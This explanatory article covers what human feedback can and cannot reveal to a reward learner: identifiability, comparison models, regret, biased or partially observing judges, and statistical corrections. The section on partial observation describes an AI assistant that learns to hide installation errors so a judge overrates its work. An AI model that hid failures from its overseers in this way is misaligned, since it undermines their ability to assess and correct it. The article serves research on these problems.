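They then rewarded answers at random. In one experiment, two versions of the model trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The earlier version gained 2.9 percentage points on average over 16 runs, while the later one, which had begun to train on selected high-quality text, gained 13.7. Its best run went from 13.5% to 57%. The averages are the fairer measure, because finding the best run requires someone to check the answers, but they also show that a model can improve when the rewards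 carry no information about which answers are correct.

A rise in the pass rate doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts taught the model what the judge wanted, because some of the rise may come from habits that almost any training would have strengthened. A developer can check by training a second copy of the original model on random verdicts and comparing the two models' pass rates.

### Selecting a behaviour and specifying a new one

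Suppose the editor wants every article to open with a one-sentence summary, and one in 50 of the assistant's drafts already does. Singling out those drafts takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. If she approves only drafts with a summary, a few approvals are enough to make summaries more common. Each verdict then carries more information as the pass rate rises.

If the assistant never writes a summary, she rejects every draft. Every advantage is then zero, and the assistant can't tell whether she wants a summary, a shorter article or a different subject. Thinking Machines says of its own calculation that a model learns nothing if it never earns a reward. One written example or one sentence of instruction would tell the assistant that she wants a summary, which no number of rejections could do.

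A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so whether a behaviour ever appears depends in practice on how many attempts the developer can run. A behaviour that appears once in a million attempts has about a 27% chance of appearing at least once in 320,000. Developers can also reach a rare behaviour in stages. If two habits each appear independently in 1% of drafts, both appear together in only one draft in 10,000. If the editor first approves drafts with either habit, and training raises each to 90%, both appear together in 81%. This works only if the judge accepts partial success, so it fails with a test that passes only fully correct answers.

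Nearly all this evidence comes from maths and programming, where a program can check the result. Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies the method to a matter of style, updating a handful to a few hundred parameters to adjust how high a robot holds an object while carrying it.

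Human verdicts are slow to collect and sometimes wrong. If the editor took two minutes over each draft, 320,000 verdicts would take her more than five years of full-time work. Her mistakes do the most harm when passes are rare. If 1% of drafts are acceptable and she misjudges 5% of all drafts, about five in six of her approvals are mistakes, and each verdict carries 0.04 of a bit instead of the 0.08 it would carry if she made none. A developer who relies on human judges therefore has even more reason to raise the pass rate, with instructions or written examples, before asking for verdicts.

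## Differences that no answer reveals

Suppose the assistant's software has a single switch for British style, which controls both spelling and quotation marks. Rule 11 asks for British spelling and rule 12 for single quotation marks, so every draft either follows both rules or breaks both. The editor approves a draft with the switch on and rejects the same draft with it off. The editor may want rule 11, rule 12, or both. All three possibilities lead to the same verdict on every draft the assistant can write, so no number of further verdicts can show which is correct.

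When answers are partly random, a target is not identifiable if a yes to any given question is just as likely under some other target. No number of answers can then tell the two apart, because repeating a question only improves the learner's estimate of a probability they share.

Comparisons narrow the possibilities a little. Suppose the assistant knows that rule 3 is on and repeatedly asks the editor to compare an American-style draft that breaks only rules 11 and 12 with a British-style draft that breaks only rule 3. If rules 11 and 12 are both on, the editor always picks the British-style draft. If only one of them is on, the drafts tie and the editor picks at random, so the editor soon picks the American-style draft at least once. But no comparison shows which of the two rules is on.

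### Sorting rewards into groups

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to describe what feedback cannot determine. They represent the target as a reward function and group together reward functions that would produce the same answers to every question. With unlimited answers, the learner can find the right group but can't tell which of its members is the target.

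Reward functions can be grouped by the answers they would produce, or by the result they lead to in the intended use, such as the best behaviour. The feedback is sufficient if every group with the same answers lies entirely inside one group with the same result. In symbols, let f(R) be the answers that a reward function R would produce and g(R) the result the learner needs. Then f(R₁) = f(R₂) must always imply g(R₁) = g(R₂).

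Approvals don't distinguish between the three targets for rules 11 and 12, so all three fall in one group. That does no harm if the assistant only has to set its switch, because all three call for British style. But if it has to write a style guide for freelancers, it won't know whether to include rule 11, rule 12 or both. Comparisons split the group in two, but that is still not enough for the style guide.

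### A ranking that can hide the best choice

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) includes a decision problem that shows how much a ranking can leave out. In the magazine version of the problem, the assistant can write a plain headline, worth 0 points to the editor, or a playful one. The playful headline is equally likely to be a hit or to draw complaints, and complaints are worth −10 points.

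| Value of a hit | Average value of a playful headline | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | Playful |
| 9 | −0.5 | Plain |

If the editor compares results and never makes a mistake, she ranks a hit above a plain headline and a plain headline above complaints. She gives the same ranking whether a hit is worth 11 or 9, so the assistant can't learn from her answers which headline to write.

The assistant could tell from the editor's mistakes whether a hit is worth 11 or 9 to her. If she follows the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks the plain headline over a hit about once in 60,000 comparisons when a hit is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is worth 9. The assistant would need roughly 50,000 answers to tell these rates apart with 95% reliability. An editor whose scores were all a tenth as large would be much less consistent. She would pick the hit 75% of the time if it were worth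 1.1 and 71% if it were worth 0.9, so the assistant would need only about 1,400 answers.

This works only because her error rate depends on how close the scores are. If she picked the wrong result 10% of the time regardless of the gap between the scores, she would choose the hit 90% of the time in both cases, and the assistant would learn no more than it would from a perfect judge.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) doubt that real choices reveal strength of preference in this way. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry formula would give the two improvements about the same value. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so a developer can't observe how often people would choose each response.

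### What comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons would leave undetermined in multi-step tasks, where each action moves the system from one state to another and earns some reward. The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Below, a "fragment" is any possible stretch of steps, and a "run" is a complete sequence from a starting state.

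| Comparisons | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Fragments, without errors | Overall scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some tasks, any change that keeps zero at zero and the order of the step rewards the same |
| Runs, without errors | At least potential shaping, overall scale and rewards for unreachable steps |
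| Gambles between runs, without errors | Exactly potential shaping, overall scale and rewards for unreachable steps |

The results for Bradley-Terry errors assume that the learner knows how quickly the judge's error rate falls as the gap in value grows. Otherwise the learner can't tell whether errors are rare because the differences in value are large or because the judge is consistent, so it can't determine the overall scale of the values either.

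*Potential shaping* moves reward from one step to another. It gives each state s a credit Φ(s), then pays the credit when the system enters the state and takes it back when the system leaves:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose an article goes from outline to draft to publication, and the only reward is 10, for publication. With γ at 0.9, the total is 0.9 × 10, or 9. If the draft has a credit of 4, writing it earns 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, and publishing it earns 10 − 4, or 6. The total is 3.6 + 0.9 × 6, which is still 9.

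Shaping changes the total for every complete run by the credit of its starting state. Runs that start in the same state therefore keep their order, as do the behaviours that produce them. Every starting state must have the same credit to preserve comparisons between runs that start in different states. Comparisons of fragments can reveal shaping, because a judge who sees only the step from outline to draft would value it at 0 under one reward and 3.6 under the other.

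Impossible steps are a different problem, because the answers place no limit on their rewards. For example, if the software always spells out numbers below ten, it never breaks that rule, so the learned reward for breaking it could be any number, positive or negative.

### Three cases in which the usual model fails

In the usual model of comparisons, people prefer whichever segment of behaviour has the larger total reward, which Knox and colleagues call the *partial return*. They prove that in three cases, even unlimited comparisons of equally long segments can fail to identify the best behaviour.

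Comparisons between single steps can fail to reveal which plan someone prefers, even if the judge makes no errors, as in the headline problem, and no outcome depends on chance. Suppose the assistant can correct an article in one step that loses 2 points, or in two smaller steps that lose equal amounts. The two-step correction is better if each smaller step loses 0.5 points and worse if each loses 1.5. An editor who compares single steps prefers a smaller step in both cases, so the editor's answers don't show which correction is better.

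If a task can end early, adding a constant to the reward for every step can completely change the best behaviour. Yet it changes none of the answers when the judge compares equally long segments, even if the judge makes errors, because both totals rise by the same amount. For example, a robot that loses 1 point per step should reach its goal as soon as possible. If 2 points are added to every step, it gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal for ever. When Knox and colleagues trained on such tasks without a workaround, the usual model performed catastrophically badly.

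In the remaining case, each segment has only one step and the discount factor γ is unknown. Suppose the choice is between 5 points now and 6 points one step later. The later reward is worth 5.4 if γ is 0.9 but 4.8 if γ is 0.8, and comparisons of single steps can't show which value of γ is right.

These proofs are consistent with the results of Skalse and colleagues, who assume that the learner knows the discount factor and can compare fragments of different lengths. For example, if a judge with Bradley-Terry errors compares a one-step fragment with a two-step fragment, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the gap between their totals, and so changes how often she picks each.

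Developers who train chatbots usually treat a whole response as one step. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the differences between models of preference then effectively disappear. The differences matter more when people judge parts of a longer task, such as an agent's unfinished work.

### Judging decisions by their regret

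Knox and colleagues propose that people compare segments by *regret*, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones:

regret = sum over steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

V*(s) is the best average total available from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best still available after taking action a. The regret of that action is the difference, V*(s) − Q*(s, a). If a hit is worth 11, a playful headline has no regret, even when it draws complaints, and a plain one has a regret of 0.5. If a hit is worth 9, the two regrets swap, so the editor's preferences reverse. In both cases, the preferences show the assistant which headline to write.

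This works in general because no segment has negative regret, and only segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are best in each state, whether or not the judge makes errors.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short drives by a delivery van in a simple computer game. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for guessing. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the training set was small, though both models did well with enough data.

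The regret model assumes that the judge knows which actions are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach treasure on its right. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge of the grid reappears on the right, and so prefers that it go left. A learner that knows the real layout and uses the regret model would conclude that the left holds a large reward.

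Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment by its total reward plus the value the person expects after its final state. The learner estimates both parts, so the mistaken belief affects only the expected value, and the reward estimate stays correct. They prove that this method recovers the person's goals if the person compares segments by the futures they imagine would follow.

A learner that leaves out expected value can also be misled when its judges have accurate beliefs. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The learner used partial returns, and the system it trained stopped at the top of the ladder. People had presumably preferred segments that approached the key, and the learner treated progress towards it as a goal in itself.

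Another approach is to get people to answer in the way the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to compare segments by regret or by partial return, and the people's answers then closely followed the model they had been taught. But when people had to apply the training to a new task, their answers no longer followed one of the two models, possibly because the process was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller and less reliable effect.

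### When the remaining ambiguity matters

If the task stays the same, much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model are enough to find the best behaviour, because shaping, scale and the rewards for unreachable steps don't affect it. Error-free comparisons of fragments are an exception, as the headline problem shows.

The ambiguity can do harm when a developer reuses a reward in a changed environment. If the magazine switches to software that lets the assistant write "7", a reward model that happened to give a bonus for numerals will lead the assistant to use them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about RLHF, where comparisons determine score differences only for the kinds of responses they cover.

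A change in the odds of an action's outcomes can be just as harmful if the feedback revealed only each action's average reward. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for A and −10 for B average 0, as do −10 for A and 10 for B, so both produce the same feedback. If the chance of A rises to 90%, the averages become 8 and −8. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from such feedback can assign any average to every action whose odds have changed.

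Regret comparisons have this weakness because regret depends only on the average value of each action. Partial-return comparisons avoid it by ranking the outcomes themselves. So regret comparisons give less assurance that the learned reward will still work after the task changes, even though they are better at identifying the best behaviour in the original task when the judge makes no errors.

### Choosing well under every reward that fits

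The test used by Skalse and colleagues has a yes or no result. Feedback fails it even if the rewards that fit would lead to almost equally good behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much the learner could lose. For each choice x, they find the largest loss L(r, x) under any reward r that fits the feedback, then pick the choice for which this is smallest:

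min over x of max over r of L(r, x).

Suppose the assistant knows only that a hit is worth between 0 and 20 points. A playful headline is then worth between −5 and 5 points on average. If the assistant always writes plain headlines or always writes playful ones, it may lose up to 5 points on average compared with the best choice. If it chooses between them with equal probability, it can lose at most 2.5 on average.

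Suppose the editor says she would rather gamble on a playful headline than have a plain one. The value of a hit could still be anything from 10 to 20, but a playful headline is at least as good as a plain one throughout that range. One answer therefore reduces the largest possible loss to zero, even though the reward is still far from identified.

Lazzati and Metelli also ran a simulation in which a learner had to estimate how strongly a person, Alice, preferred one way of driving to another. The true strength was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards still consistent with that feedback gave strengths from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't establish which way of driving she preferred. Their method chose the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Most existing methods pick any reward that fits the feedback, which could have produced an error as large as 1.64.

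The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those that fit the answers. One wrong answer could rule out the true reward, just as it can remove the target during greedy halving. The method also gives full weight to the worst case, however unlikely. A learner with a trustworthy prior might do better on average by weighting each reward by its probability.

### Questions that reveal more

A new question helps only if it distinguishes targets that the existing questions can't tell apart. The assistant could switch to a program that sets spelling and quotation marks separately, then submit one draft that breaks only rule 11 and another that breaks only rule 12. The two verdicts would distinguish targets that a million drafts from the old program could not. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two kinds of feedback reveals more than either alone if each separates some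 rewards that the other doesn't. They add that most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so collecting feedback in several environments may help more.

Absolute judgments can supply information missing from comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that gives each response an average score and a standard deviation, to allow for varying opinions. Doubling every average and standard deviation would change none of the comparison probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot determine these values. Asking whether a response meets each of two fixed standards can. Suppose "acceptable" means a score above 0 and "excellent" means a score above 1. If 84% of judgments call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, and scores follow a normal distribution, the average must be 1 and the standard deviation about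 1.

Developers may also need to know how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 points, and another improves the wording of two other responses, which is worth 0.2 points each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only the direction of each preference can always choose the best model.

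Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and participants reported that each took about 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is expected, because the first model was tested on the same kind of answer it was trained on. The payments were also hypothetical, so the amounts may not match what people would really pay.

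More comparisons of the usual kind would not resolve any of these ambiguities. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that such comparisons also can't separate what people value from what they happen to notice or choose by default.

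## Judges who are wrong in the same way every time

Suppose the last four of the magazine's 20 rules concern footnotes, and the editor wants all four followed. Her screen hides footnotes until she clicks on them, and she never clicks. She therefore approves every draft that breaks only footnote rules, just as she would if she didn't care whether those rules were followed.

Asking the judge again doesn't help, just as it doesn't when she misremembers a rule, because she makes the same error every time. With more verdicts, the assistant becomes surer of what she will approve but learns nothing about the footnotes she wants.

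The assistant could ask her directly whether she wants rule 17 followed. She would say yes, which would conflict with her verdicts. Most people would conclude that she hadn't looked at the footnotes, but that conclusion depends on an assumption about how people behave.

### Values and reasoning errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all her reasoning errors. A learner sees only the behaviour, p(R).

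They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof chooses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. If the learner knows nothing about the planner, every reward function fits everything the person does. The rows below all predict the editor's behaviour equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
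|---|---|
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| Exactly what she does | She always does what she wants |
| The opposite of what she does | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Good articles with tidy footnotes | Sensibly, but without opening footnotes |

Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her reply is also behaviour. The learner still has to assume that she usually means what she says.

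Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not lead to the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Every such program contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The explanations in the first three rows add almost nothing to that information, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. The realistic explanation is probably longer because it needs many more details about when people make mistakes, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it.

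We can't even tell a reward from its opposite by comparing how simple the explanations are. For any explanation of a person's behavior, there is another in which she wants the opposite and pursues the opposite of what she wants, so she behaves the same way. The second explanation is only a few symbols longer in any programming language that can express such reversals briefly.

The theorem allows any planner, including one that makes someone work against her own wishes all her life. Few people would seriously describe an editor that way. Preferences may therefore still be learnable, but the theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions it can't get from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They suggest that people already share many of them, because people often agree about when someone has acted irrationally.

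### Adding assumptions about people

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from data how a person plans. They assumed that she plans the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough, because the mirror-image explanation also works in every task. They therefore added a second assumption, either that the person behaves almost optimally or that the learner already knows what she wants in some tasks.

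Shah and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that represented the planner was inaccurate, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that learners will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

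*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds in more of that knowledge. Its learner assumes that people may hold false beliefs or give too much weight to immediate rewards, and infers these errors together with their preferences. A few actions still often fit several sets of preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people are rational can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour altogether. If the learner models people's errors correctly, those errors can provide additional information about what they want.

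Experiments can sometimes replace assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers may be able to separate preferences from beliefs by observing how people's behaviour changes across environments. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, worked out when one such experiment succeeds. An observer watches a user choose repeatedly among options but can't see the results. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time then seems to her to work 70% of the time. She chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if it really worked 70% of the time, so watching her choices can't reveal the bias.

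The observer can instead make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias dismisses the failures and keeps choosing it. The test wouldn't detect a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because that user would react to the forced failures as an unbiased user does.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

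The editor's hidden footnotes are an example of *partial observation*. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers train an AI system on the preferences of a judge who sees only part of what they are judging.

In the main example, an AI assistant installs software and the judge sees only a log. The assistant can skip a package, install it normally or install it with error messages hidden. If the log doesn't mention the package, the judge can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

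Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 5 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5, and skipping the package 0. A normal attempt is then worth 0.5 points on average, and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 0. But a judge who thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, rather than a skipped package, values that log at −0.5. To this judge, attempts with hidden errors seem worth (5 − 0.5)/2, or 2.25 points, so training favours hiding errors. The normal attempt looks better only if the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

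Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The system leads the judge to overestimate its work by more, and so appears better than a system that behaves optimally.

Lang and colleagues call the opposite failure *overjustification*. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can print a long log. If the judge suspects that silence means skipped work, the assistant learns to print the log. The judge then underestimates the assistant's work less, but gets a log they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

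They prove that at least one of these failures must occur when the behaviour that looks best to the judge differs from the behaviour that is best. Let J be the true average value of a behaviour and J_obs its average value as the judge sees it. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The behaviour that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the behaviour that is best, so the left side is larger. So either E⁺ is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is smaller, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the judge.

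Developers could do better if they knew what the judge believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of a ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. A learner that accounted for this mistake could attribute the reward to grasping instead.

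Even perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs may not be enough to determine what the judge wants. In the installation example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant hid error messages, so the judge's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that gives a very high reward to success with hidden errors can still fit those choices. In the example with the long log, knowing the judge's beliefs is enough.

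Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of these examples. Ordinary training never found the best action, while training that took account of the judge's view found it in three of the four, although they attribute one success to luck. They also prove that when the beliefs do determine the values, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the values.

Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A learner can recover the judge's values if the judge's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The editor's beliefs about footnotes never vary, because she never sees them. An assistant that knows this will stop concluding that the footnote rules are off, but it still won't know which ones are on.

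### Two proposed limits on feedback

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, offers a formula for how much systematic bias can cost. It compares two possible worlds that differ only in a share a of cases. After n questions, the learner's behaviour in at least one world falls short of the best by at least

(g/4) exp(−nak),

where g is the loss from acting as if in the wrong world, and k measures how much the judge's answers differ between the worlds. The formula suggests that enough questions can make the guaranteed loss as small as we like.

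But the two worlds, as the paper defines them, produce the same answers. In the affected cases, the better action in one world is the worse action in the other. The judge favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. With two drafts and ε at 0.1, the probabilities are:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better draft | A | B |
| Chance that the judge picks the better draft | 60% | 40% |
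| Chance that the judge picks A | 60% | 60% |

The reward and the bias both flip between the two worlds, so the answers are the same in each. The value of k should be zero, but Gaikwad uses 0.081. If 5% of cases are affected, the formula guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.4% of g after 1,000 questions. But if a wrong choice is equally bad in both worlds, every learner loses at least half of g in one of them, however many questions it asks. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if two worlds produce the same records but require different actions, any method that uses only those records chooses wrongly at least half the time in one of them.

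A flag marking the affected cases would solve the problem only if it also showed which way the judge is biased. Gaikwad argues that marking the cases is enough, and by his formula about 4,600 questions would then reduce the loss to 1% of g. But his proof counts votes for the truly better draft, which the learner can't identify, and a majority vote on the flagged cases favours draft A in both worlds.

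We could repair the formula by letting the judge favour the better draft 60% of the time in both worlds. The answers would then differ between the two worlds, but the judge's errors would be random, so the formula would no longer describe systematic bias.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, proposes a lower limit on error that no number of additional labels can reduce. In this model, what a person wants first becomes an internal judgment and then an answer, and at most C bits of information get through. If there are M equally likely targets and each wrong choice costs one point, Fano's inequality gives an average loss of at least

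1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

Whether more labels help depends on what C measures. For a single yes or no answer about the editor's 20-bit list, C is 1 and the lower limit on the loss is 0.9. But 20 correct answers to direct questions would reveal the whole list. If C is the capacity of one answer, m answers about the same target can carry up to mC bits, and the lower limit falls to zero at 19 answers.

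Cao's proof gives the learner one answer about one target. The paper later considers m answers with a combined capacity of m times C, but each is about a new target, so more labels can't lower the limit. That reasoning doesn't apply to a developer who asks many questions about one stable set of wishes.

The claim does hold if C measures everything the judge's understanding can contribute, across all possible answers. The editor's verdicts on drafts can reveal at most 16 of the 20 bits, because they carry no information about the four footnote rules. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 15%, but the actual minimum is 94%, because the assistant has to guess four settings and gets them all right only once in 16 attempts. More verdicts from this editor won't lower that minimum, but verdicts from an editor who opens the footnotes could.

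### Judges who differ in ways the learner can't see

Pooled judgments can mislead a learner even when every judge answers correctly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes four students worse off by 1 point each and a fifth student better off by 50 points. The average gain is 9.2 points per student, but four of the five students vote against including it.

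The comparisons don't record which students have low incomes, so the learner fits one score per response to everyone's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden differences spread people's scores in the same way for every response. Otherwise the two rankings may differ, and even unlimited anonymous comparisons can't always recover the ranking by average value.

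The pooled ranking can favour a compromise that few people like much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, but if the readers make no mistakes, it beats each alternative two thirds of the time. With Bradley-Terry errors, it still wins 50.3% of the time, so a learner with enough data ranks it first.

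The result can also depend on which responses the developer includes. In another of their examples, raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the learned order of the other two, even with unlimited data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) lists a related condition for learning what causes people's preferences: no hidden factor can affect both what people see and what they prefer. Chatbot users may break this condition by choosing their own prompts.

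Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of labels known to come from the same person are enough for an approximate correction. If every type of person judges every pair, a learner can eventually find the behaviour with the best average value. But their method for training a language model directly on these judgments uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no reliable method of this kind can use the rest.

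### Detecting and correcting shared errors

Hidden differences in the standards judges use can show up in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They used the HH-RLHF preferences, in which people judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. When they combined the data without labeling which standard each person had used, the figure fell to 53%.

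The range can also prevent mistakes. Some prompts are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher than the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that used the low end of each predicted range did so for 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

When every judge makes the same error, their answers don't disagree, so the learner has to look for the error deliberately. Gaikwad suggests comparing a reward model's predictions with a small audited sample, or changing one part of a question to see whether the answer changes. The assistant could submit the same draft twice, once with correct footnotes and once with a footnote that cites a book that doesn't exist. If the editor approves both, either she doesn't care about the false citation or she hasn't checked it. Asking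 her to open the footnotes and judge again would help distinguish the two.

Gaikwad also suggests training two reward models on different information and looking for disagreements. This would miss the footnote problem if both models learned from her verdicts.

Some remedies give the judge a better view. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many quick judgments with a few laborious ones in which the judge sees everything that happened. They also suggest letting the judge question the AI system about its work, although getting reliable answers is an unsolved problem. An outside check can avoid the judge's limited view altogether. In the installation example, a program could test whether the software runs instead of relying on the log.

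Developers can also use a small set of trusted labels to correct a large set of cheaper ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI judges, which may favour longer answers or answers that appear first. The AI judge labels the pairs that people have judged, and the method measures the difference between the two sets of labels and subtracts that difference from the results for the remaining pairs.

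Suppose an AI judge picks the longer response in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs of the same kind, people pick the longer response 58% of the time and the AI judge picks it 72% of the time. The AI judge's bias is therefore about 14 percentage points, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 56%. Pooling the 10,000 AI labels with the 400 human labels would give 69.5%, because the AI labels greatly outnumber the human ones.

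The AI labels improve the estimate most when the AI judge agrees with people on individual pairs. If they disagree on 20% of the 400 pairs, the 10,000 AI labels add very little: the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for the human labels alone. If the human sample contains different kinds of responses from the AI-labeled sample, the method also has to reweight the human sample, which can make the correction less precise.

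Xia and colleagues tested their methods on summaries, dialogue and text with a positive or negative tone. The corrected methods did better than simple mixing and came close to training on trusted labels throughout, although some tests used models in place of people.

The correction treats the human labels as correct. If the people in the trusted sample never open footnotes either, the correction will make the AI judge's labels match their mistaken ones, even if the AI judge read the footnotes.

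## Getting more out of each judgment

A judge who checks every footnote makes fewer mistakes but takes longer over each judgment. If each judgment takes hours and nearly all are rejections, a learner may never get a yes.

Two people argued over such a case on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, in comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* The post considers asking an AI system for a plan to cure cancer. It argues that most plans that would work involve gaining power in ways that harm people, so a judge would have to read a great many to find a good one. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that it mattered much how rare good plans are (his side of the exchange appears in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*). Singling out the best 1% of plans takes about 7 bits, and singling out one plan in ten billion takes only about 33. He suggested training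 a model to imitate the judge's verdicts and using it to search for good plans, much as in RLHF.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, objected that the imitation would have nothing to learn from. If one plan in 10^8 is good and judging a plan takes ten hours, the first approval takes about 10^9 hours, or roughly 100,000 years. (At one in ten billion, the rate that matches 33 bits, it would take 11 million years.)

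Steinhardt replied that this is true only if the judge can say nothing except good or bad. In an earlier experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. They could do this before any attempt succeeded. A judge could also mark the part of a plan that is wrong, and a very capable AI system might predict what the judge would approve without having seen an example. But Steinhardt thought 33 bits was far too optimistic, and he gave even odds that the true number was between 1,000 and 100,000.

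Habryka agreed that comparisons would help, but doubted that they could supply even 33 bits in a reasonable time. He was more hopeful about detailed feedback on what was wrong with a plan.

On the first point he was probably too pessimistic. If each comparison gave a full bit and took 20 hours, ten for each plan, 33 comparisons would take 660 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Steinhardt's own estimate is the bigger problem for his case, because at the same rate 1,000 bits would take one person ten years and 100,000 bits would take 1,000 years.

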